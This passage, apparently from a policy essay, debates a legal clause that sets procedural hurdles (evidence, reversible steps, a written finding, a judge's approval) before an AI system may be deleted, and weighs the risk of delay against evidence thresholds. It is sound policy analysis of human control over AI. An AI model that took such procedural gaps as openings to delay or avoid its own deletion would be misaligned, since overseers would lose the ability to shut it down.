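People who prefer open-ended weighing would object that the same clause could delay a justified deletion until it is too late. Four of its requirements must be met before the deletion: the evidence, the reversible steps, the written finding and the judge. If each has an independent 5% chance of taking too long, almost one in five justified orders would fail. The Australian law firm Lander & Rogers makes a similar point about Australia's power, which requires a technical and legal assessment in a high-risk situation, along with prescriptive procedural steps. Rehearsals would reduce the risk of delay but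 not eliminate it.

Their deeper complaint is that the evidence threshold is far too high under the decision rule. The best reply is that an official's estimate of "one in five" is only a hurried guess. Whether that justifies a threshold ten times higher than the rule suggests depends on how inaccurate officials' guesses are, which nobody has measured for AI.

A defender of the strict limit would delete paragraph 4, so that no permanent step could be taken if the judge didn't answer the telephone. Someone who favours weighing would expand it to let the second agency approve anything the judge could. The choice would hardly matter if test calls showed that a judge almost always answers within 15 minutes.
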